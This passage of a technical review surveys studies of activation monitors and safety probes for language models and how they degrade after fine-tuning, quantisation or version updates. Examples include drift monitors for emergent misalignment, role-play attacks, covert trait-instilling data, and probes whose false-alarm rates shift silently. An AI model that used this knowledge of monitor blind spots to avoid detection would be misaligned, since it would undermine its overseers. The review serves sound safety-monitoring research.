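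Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well such shifts predict behaviour. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training, as when a model trained on bad medical advice starts giving dangerous answers on other subjects. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA. Before fine-tuning, they took seven directions from each model, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

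Nghiem and colleagues then fitted a regression on four datasets to predict the share of misaligned answers, and tested it on 468 saved versions (checkpoints) from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and 217 exceeded that threshold.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
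| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than the plain length of the shift, but its AUROC was lower, so much of the difference in misses comes from where each measure's threshold fell. The seven directions missed fewer dangerous checkpoints than either measure and had a higher AUROC than both, while raising no more false alarms than the plain length. Seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent, so having seven numbers instead of one does not explain the improvement.

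Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless training produced 72 per cent as much drift as the dangerous training, but the monitor predicted only 21 per cent as much misalignment. With the old thresholds, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of harmless ones.

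The monitor depends heavily on its calibration. It missed about 21.5 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when the fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, and all of them when applied unchanged to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 16.4 per cent. The calibration data also needs to include examples of dangerous training. The monitor missed 7.6 per cent when every harmful-advice dataset was removed from that data, and 68 per cent when the extreme-sports data was removed as well. The alarm came before the misbehaviour in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four.

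Fine-tuning has a general effect on activations, which makes drift along any single trait direction harder to interpret. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to show a different trait, and measured their average activation shifts on 50 neutral prompts. An axis common to all of them accounted for 52 per cent of the length of a typical shift. Even with that axis removed, the shifts for behaviourally opposite traits, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Harmless fine-tuning would also cause a shift along any persona vector that overlaps with the common axis, which may explain some of the false alarms.

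### The assistant direction

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model is from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over fully played roles from the average activation over its default answers. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis.

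To test whether position along the assistant axis predicts harmful answers, researchers asked each model to play a role, recorded its position, and then asked a harmful question. Across 2,750 of these role-play openings, position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Distance from the assistant does not identify the role a model has taken on. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers.

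The axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues kept activations above a minimum position along it, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent without reducing the models' scores on ability tests. But all these experiments changed the prompt or the activations, not the weights, so the correlations don't show how well the axis would detect a harmful update.

The axis also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) estimated the assistant axis separately in different languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.725 for languages with plentiful training data and 0.604 for those with little. A monitor built from English prompts may therefore measure something slightly different for users who write in Swahili.

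### Learning which features differ

All these methods need someone to name the property in advance. A monitor for refusal won't detect that a model has started to flatter its users. An alternative is to train a second, simpler model to distinguish the old activations from the new ones.

A crosscoder is a network trained to describe two models with one shared dictionary. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain, each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. For a given text, the crosscoder computes how active each latent is, and only a few are active at once. Every latent has two vectors, one for each model, and adding up the active latents' vectors approximately reconstructs that model's activations. If a latent's vector has length *a* in the old model and *b* in the new one, its score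 is

½ · (1 + (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*))

A score near 0.5 means both models use the concept about equally. A score near 1 means the old model's vector has almost no length, so the concept appears to be new.

Minder and colleagues found that many of these apparently new concepts were not new. To keep few latents active, the usual training method penalizes each latent by its activity times (*a* + *b*), which can create false differences between the models. If the old model uses a concept only weakly, the penalty can push *a* to zero even though the old model has the concept. The penalty is also the same for one latent with two vectors of length 1 as for two latents with one such vector each, so the crosscoder can represent a shared concept twice, once as new and once as lost.

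One way to test whether a latent is really new is to check how well it explains the old model's activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the supposedly new latents failed this test. A different training method, BatchTopK, largely avoided both errors by keeping a fixed number of latents active on average instead of penalizing vector length. The chat-only latents it found included several linked to different reasons for refusing and one linked to false information. An operator who counted new latents from the older kind of crosscoder would have had many false alarms.

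Activation-difference analysis needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and its original, then averaged the differences in activations over the samples at each of the first five tokens. The average captures the constant shift that CKA and Procrustes discard by centring. Translating it into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a Qwen model trained on number sequences that covertly instilled a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

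An AI agent that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, the trace seems to come from overfitting to training data on a single topic, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed it. The method might therefore detect a crude, narrow fine-tune but miss a vendor's update trained on varied data.

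### Testing for cause

A feature that differs between two models may not be the reason they behave differently. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment, question-answering and translation tasks. They estimated which internal connections each task relied on by calculating the effect of corrupting them, then confirmed the estimates by actually replacing the signals. The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were mostly not the ones that mattered most for the task.

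Behaviour can also change with almost no change along the monitored direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited models' weights along a chosen direction and then fine-tuned them. In one case, fine-tuning undid 69 per cent of the behavioural effect of an edit that suppressed refusal. Yet across 20 runs it never reversed more than 0.79 per cent of the edit in the weights, so the models had recovered their behaviour through some other change. The correlation between recovery in behaviour and recovery in the weights was 0.23, which could easily be chance.

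Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a more direct test. After each round of fine-tuning, they estimated the updated model's own refusal direction, deleted it from the activations, and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 harmful prompts that they had not used to find it. If nearly all of them disappear, refusal still depends on that direction and it is worth monitoring. On Llama, after training on examples of refusals, most refusals survived the deletion, so a monitor tracking that direction would have measured something that the model's refusals no longer depended on. For each update, the test requires generating 120 answers and judging them with a classifier, which gives up part of the speed that made activations attractive.

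## Do safety probes still work after a model update?

An operator who keeps an old probe after updating the model can use it as a functional test, because the probe is a safeguard that may stop working. A probe scores an activation *x* as *w·x + b*, so if an update moves a prompt's activation by δ, the score changes by *w·δ*. Movement perpendicular to *w* does not change the score, however large it is.

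The effect on AUROC depends on how *w·δ* differs between prompts. If *w·δ* is the same for every prompt, AUROC stays the same. If it varies at random, the old probe separates harmful from harmless prompts less well. If it is larger for harmful prompts, the probe separates them better than before.

A probe can also fail when the model's behaviour has not changed, for example after a rotation of the residual stream. The operator then loses a safeguard, but the model's answers are no more dangerous than before. Researchers call a probe stale when an update has made it unreliable.

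### Which updates make probes stale?

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran them unchanged on updated versions. Duan trained each kind at six layers on five samples of the data. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA fine-tunes (on general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three with the adapter merged into the weights, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a 4-bit model. Three of the quantised formats were not available for Gemma, leaving 2,520 combinations, or cells.

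| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which also tends to preserve its activations. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. With the cutoff for a large drop set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7 per cent of quantisation cells had one, compared with more than 35 per cent for every kind of fine-tuning.

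Part of the gap between LoRA and QLoRA may come from the data, because Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three datasets.

The large number of cells also makes the percentages look more certain than they are. The grid contains only eight trained adapters, four per model. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference to which cells failed, and the five probes at each layer shared most of their training data. However, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

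Some probes went stale much more often than others:

| Probe | What it separates | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Prompts with and without personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.95 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | High- and low-stakes versions of template prompts | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
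| Refusal | Unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.99 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

Part of this spread arises because the same loss of separation between classes lowers AUROC less when AUROC is near 1. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, then AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the normal distribution function. If an update removes a fifth of *d* from both the refusal probe and the private-data probe, the refusal probe's AUROC falls by 0.018, from 0.993 to 0.975, while the private-data probe's falls by 0.053, from 0.848 to 0.794. Only the second would count as a large drop. As a share of *d*, the median losses in the table are roughly 8 per cent for refusal probes and 31 per cent for private-data probes, so private-data probes still lost about four times as much.

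Another reason is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates taught the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which is what the private-data probe detects. The refusal probe, however, stayed accurate even when the update retrained the model's refusals. Duan takes this as evidence that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its probe stale. But the refusal probe's labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, so the result is little evidence about probes that predict refusals.

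Duan also tried to predict which probes would go stale before running them on the updated model, using features such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. For a new model, their correlation was only 0.03 higher than the table's. An operator could use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not to skip the tests.

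In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found smaller changes than Duan did. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons of public models. In their own nine LoRA runs, the median change was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Their models, data and training were different from Duan's, and they cannot say which of these accounts for the difference.

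### Did the update move the information or destroy it?

A probe may go stale because the model no longer represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or because it now represents this difference along another direction. One way to tell is to train a new probe on the updated model's activations. If the information is gone, the new probe will fail too. In 42 cells that Duan checked, new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC.

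Retraining requires labelled prompts, and with labels a new probe might succeed by picking up a different clue. Realignment avoids both problems:

1. Run unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation *x′* into the old activation for the same prompt.
3. Apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations, which gives the score *w·*(A*x′*) *+ b*.

If A is a matrix, this score equals (Aᵀ*w*)·*x′* + *b*, so realignment amounts to giving the probe new weights. A was fitted without labels showing which prompts were harmful, and it cannot add information that *x′* lacks. If the old probe works again, the new activations must still contain the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

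Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, and both made the probes much worse.

The rule for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. If the rule is read literally, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would meet the second condition without any repair. The AUROC values are more convincing evidence that realignment worked. Private-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

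*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into separate features). It found that a base model's features remained relevant after fine-tuning but became active in different patterns.

Realignment does not always work this well. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the performance gap between frozen and retrained probes, but it sometimes stopped improving before it matched the retrained probe, or did worse than the unchanged frozen probe. Shire and Kim also found in their own tests that realignment can preserve AUROC but still leave the false-positive rate wrong at the old threshold. An operator also needs the old model or its saved activations to fit the map.

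### Probes that survive a rotation

A probe can still work after fine-tuning has moved a model's activations a long way. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version. The other was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers had fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with that stronger model.

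The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos also measured each model's safety direction, the difference in means between the unsafe and safe prompts.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation of safety direction | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
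|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
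| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The fourth and fifth columns show the old probes' AUROC, which fell by at most 0.011. On 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. However, a new probe trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old one in every row. The old probes' scores stayed stable partly because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do.

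A probe can tolerate a rotation of 30 degrees. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance *d*. For 30 degrees that fraction is 0.87, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. A rotation of 60 degrees would lower it to 0.77. The old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation in the distilled models, more than this formula predicts, and Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. Real activations do not form round clouds, so a small rotation could also do more harm than the formula predicts if it turned a direction of high variance towards those weights.

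Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, but the evidence is mixed. In the table, larger rotations go with worse changes in AUROC (rank correlation about −0.83 over the eight successors), while on OR-Bench the correlation is close to zero. None of the eight probes failed, so the study shows that a probe can still work when the angle is large, but it cannot show whether the angle would have predicted a failure. The study agrees with Han and Takahashi's finding that rotation of the refusal direction was only weakly related to damage in 20 published fine-tunes.

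Tsatsos also built 38 directions from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How". Most of them rotated by similar amounts during distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

Angles between directions need a baseline too. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, notes that two estimates of the same direction differ because of sampling noise, so a cosine means little unless the researcher also reports how closely such estimates agree. Tsatsos estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, and correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

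Later stages of training may rotate a probe's direction much less than the first stage after the base model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a model recognises a test, using OLMo models at several stages of training. The base model's probe direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later ones at 7 billion parameters (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 at 32 billion (about 34 degrees). The directions from the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other (less than 4 degrees).

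Stability across an update is not by itself a reason to trust a probe, because the probe may have been poor from the start. On OR-Bench, a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.64, while the base models' probes reached 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, those probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that probes for malicious prompts had learned superficial patterns in the text rather than harm itself. Such patterns might survive an update better than a finer distinction would.

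### Describing an input by its distance from anchors

Another approach is to build a probe that does not depend on the model's coordinates. A relative representation describes an input by how similar its activation is to the activations of a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) measure this similarity by the angle between activations. They train the probe on a list of *k* angles for each input, one for each of *k* anchors.

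Suppose an input's activation is (1, 0) and the two anchors have activations (0, 1) and (1, 1). The list of angles is then 90 and 45 degrees. Rotating all three activations by the same amount leaves the list unchanged. The list also has the same length for every model, so a probe can move between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers.

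Anchored probes were tested on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each probe was trained to predict whether another classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On the BeaverTails dataset, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on a different model. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. In a separate test on trivia questions, ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length.

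Transfer sometimes failed completely. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. GPT-OSS-20B did represent the relevant information, but the anchors did not put it in a form that the transferred probes could use. An operator would need some labelled examples from the new model to detect this failure.

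Bakker and Louizos also tested updates to a single model. They trained probes on XSTest, then quantised Qwen2.5-3B and 7B or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC.

| Model and update | Ordinary probes | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantised | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.023 to −0.026 |
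| 3B, fine-tuned | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.040 to −0.074 |
| 7B, quantised | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.002 to −0.004 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.001 to −0.012 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

Joining six layers clearly helped, but immunity to rotation cannot be the reason. Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the old model in these tests, so a rotation of the new model would have changed the angles. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should cancel a rotation, but it did not improve the six-layer probes overall, and on the 3B model fine-tuned on 512 examples, their losses grew from about 0.035 to about 0.06. One-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary probes on the fine-tuned 7B model.

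The benefit may instead come from combining layers, since an update that disturbs one layer badly may disturb the others less. Bakker and Louizos compared the six-layer probe with the average result of six ordinary probes, one per layer. Comparing the six-layer probe with an ordinary probe trained on all six layers at once would show whether the anchors help.

### Can a one-degree change break a classifier?

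*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming results. The researchers trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a model's activations, each scaled to length 1, and then artificially disturbed the activations. They report that a disturbance of size 0.02, which they describe as about 1 degree, lowered the AUROC from 85 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14 per cent, and it made 72 per cent of its errors with high confidence.

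The size of the disturbance depends on which of the paper's formulas is used. This matters because hardly any probe could survive an update if one degree were enough to make it fail. The first formula adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. It is almost perpendicular to the activation, which has length 1, so the angle is the arctangent of 0.60, about 31 degrees. The angle is this large because a typical coordinate of the activation is only about 0.033 in size, not much more than the noise added to it.

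The description "about 1 degree" does fit the second formula, which adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every activation and therefore the same amount to every score. Rescaling the activations to length 1 afterwards alters the scores slightly, but should barely change their ranking, and therefore the AUROC. A large enough shift could push every comment to the same side of the threshold and reduce accuracy to 50 per cent, but it should not reduce the AUROC to that level. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three of their disturbances, including this one, reduced the AUROC to 50 per cent at the largest sizes. The third disturbance is a partial rotation of about 1.8 degrees at size 0.02.

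The appendix's explanation for the collapse does not fit the numbers either. It gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at this noise level and a threshold of about 3, below which classification falls to chance. But if the scores are bell-shaped and their size is as the appendix assumes, this much noise would lower an AUROC of 0.85 only to about 0.80. The trained classifier may be more sensitive than assumed, which could explain a larger fall under random noise.

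So the experiment probably shows that a classifier can fail when independent noise turns every activation by about 31 degrees. Real updates can move activations about that far without causing this failure. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 (angles of 16 to 38 degrees) between prompts' activations in the base and distilled models, and the probes still worked. Probes can survive such updates because fine-tuning moves the activations of related prompts in related ways, while independent noise scatters them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their disturbances may not resemble real updates, and list the size of drift in production as an open question.

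They also claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones, because one measure of separation was about 20 per cent lower in their instruction-tuned model. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so model size could explain the difference. Comparisons within the same model family suggest the opposite. In Tsatsos's study, new probes did better on all four instruction-tuned models than on their base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3 after it was trained beyond the base stage, regardless of how many labelled examples the probes were trained on.

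## Which check separates harmful updates from harmless ones?

After an update, a frozen probe can keep its AUROC and still flag far more or far fewer prompts at its old threshold. Shire and Kim measured this effect in public language models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or the threshold.

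A probe counted as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. An update can therefore damage a probe even if it improves the model's answers.

### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

The researchers tested 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, in two phases. In phase 1, six updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and a seventh replaced Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested two of these seven on a second dataset as well, which made nine combinations of update and dataset, or cells. Phase 2 had nine updates, mostly between models that already had some instruction tuning, with one cell each.

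For each cell, the researchers trained five probes at the layer that worked best on the old model. Each probe took as input the average activation over a prompt's tokens. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them, so they split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times. Each time, they set the threshold on one part and measured the false-positive rate on the other. They then averaged the results across the splits.

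The table gives seven of the 18 cells. The second column is the new false-positive rate divided by the old one.

| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
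| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. Instruction tuning of Mistral-7B produced the largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) On a service that receives a million benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that cell, and no other cell had a larger change.

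The probe also detected twice as many harmful prompts after this update, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The next version of the instruction-tuned Mistral had the opposite effect, reducing detection from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, while AUROC fell by 0.0043. An operator would have seen fewer alarms and might have mistaken this for an improvement.

No AUROC cutoff could have sorted the cells correctly. On the second dataset, Mistral-7B's instruction tuning lowered AUROC by 0.0039 and raised the false-positive rate 9.5-fold. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 lowered AUROC by 0.0040 and left the false-positive rate almost unchanged.

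Eight of the nine phase 1 cells were damaged, compared with three of nine in phase 2. The kind of update may explain this, since the four training steps in phase 2 that followed supervised fine-tuning changed the rate by factors of only 0.78 to 1.06. But input format may also explain it, since both models received plain text in phase 1, while each instruction-tuned model in phase 2 received text in its own chat template. Shire and Kim can't separate the two explanations.

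Whether a probe's false-positive rate rises or falls can depend on how the probe reads a prompt. The researchers repeated phase 2 with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, at newly chosen layers. No cell's false-positive rate doubled this time, and in three cells it fell by at least half. An operator therefore can't assume a result for one probe will hold for another on the same model.

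A looser threshold was somewhat less fragile. When the probes flagged 5 per cent of benign prompts instead of 1 per cent, six of the 18 cells counted as damaged instead of 11. The five that dropped out had modest ratios at the stricter threshold, from 2.1 to 3.2, which fell to between 1.6 and 1.8.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

A small shift in scores can multiply the false-positive rate because few benign prompts score above the threshold and many score just below it. If the benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 0.5 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags 3.4 per cent of benign prompts. If the scores also spread out by 20 per cent, the distance falls to 1.826/1.2, or 1.52 of the new standard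 deviations, and the probe flags 6.4 per cent. AUROC would stay the same if the harmful scores moved and spread out in the same way.

The estimated-rate check applies this calculation to real scores. The operator keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the frozen threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new scores, and Φ is the normal distribution function. G estimates the new false-positive rate divided by the old one, so it is 3.4 for the shift in the example and 6.4 for the shift with the wider spread. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no harmful prompts and no new labels.

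The check relies on the mean and standard deviation capturing most of what an update does to the scores. To test this, the researchers shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many passed the threshold. They recorded their predictions for phase 2 before they had any scores to evaluate. In 90.5 per cent of 63 combinations of update and layer, the calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change.

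A shift without the stretch did this in 73.0 per cent of combinations. The gap was wider in the 22 combinations where the false-positive rate had really changed, with 77.3 per cent for the shift and stretch together and 40.9 per cent for the shift alone. A check that compared only average scores would therefore miss many of these changes.

### Comparing the checks

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 layer cells, obtained by reading the nine phase 1 cells at every second layer. On average across divisions of the prompts, about 103 were damaged and 53 were not. The AUROC rule in the table uses Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

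| Check | What it uses | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Ranking of labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | All the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule raised no false alarms, but it found only two damaged cells. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed the fewest damaged cells but raised a false alarm on nearly half of the undamaged ones. This test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores for the stored benign prompts. When scores shift, that gap tends to lie in the middle of the distribution, where most of the prompts are, rather than near the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a significance level of 5 per cent, a rise of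 about 0.15 standard deviations is enough for an alarm. For bell-shaped scores, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent doubles only after a rise of 0.27 standard deviations.

The direct count compares how many stored prompts pass the threshold before and after the update. It is sometimes wrong because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts lie above the threshold at the start, so a handful of prompts can push the ratio past 2. The estimated-rate check uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they follow a bell curve, and in eight of the nine phase 1 cells the upper tail was heavier than a bell curve's. With only 200 stored prompts, the estimated rate ranked the cells better than the count did. With many thousands of prompts, counting is probably better, since its sampling error shrinks while the error from assuming a bell curve remains.

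Average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's performance from unlabelled inputs, flagged only 47.9 per cent of the damaged cells. But it ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952. The main problem was therefore its cutoff, as it was for Procrustes in Raju's comparison of drift metrics.

The 156 layer cells come from only seven updates, and neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than 156 independent results would. The percentages are also reported without confidence intervals. Results varied between updates. For Mistral-7B on the main dataset, the estimated-rate check flagged every damaged layer, but for Qwen2.5-7B it flagged only about one in three. At the selected layers, all the phase 1 damage was a rise in false positives, so there is little evidence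 on how well the check would detect a fall. On nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the check did better than in phase 1, flagging 95.9 per cent of the damaged layer cells and clearing 98.8 per cent of the others. The AUROC rule flagged 4.3 per cent of the damaged cells.

False positives about tripled after the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, but CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer. False positives rose most in Mistral-7B, where the lowest CKA was 0.918. A constant shift in the activations, which CKA ignores, could have raised the probe's scores. The researchers did not evaluate CKA as an alarm, so the Llama case shows only that an update can be harmful despite a high CKA value. A stricter CKA cutoff might have flagged that update, but it is unknown how many false alarms it would have caused.

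All the checks that use benign prompts also depend on which prompts the operator stored. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on the main benign set and 2.18 on safe prompts that contain alarming words. Tsatsos's probes also flagged more such prompts on the distilled models (38 to 68 per cent) than on the base models (29 to 42 per cent), although AUROC on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.042. An operator who cares about a particular kind of harmless request needs to count false positives on it separately.

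### The same weights on different hardware

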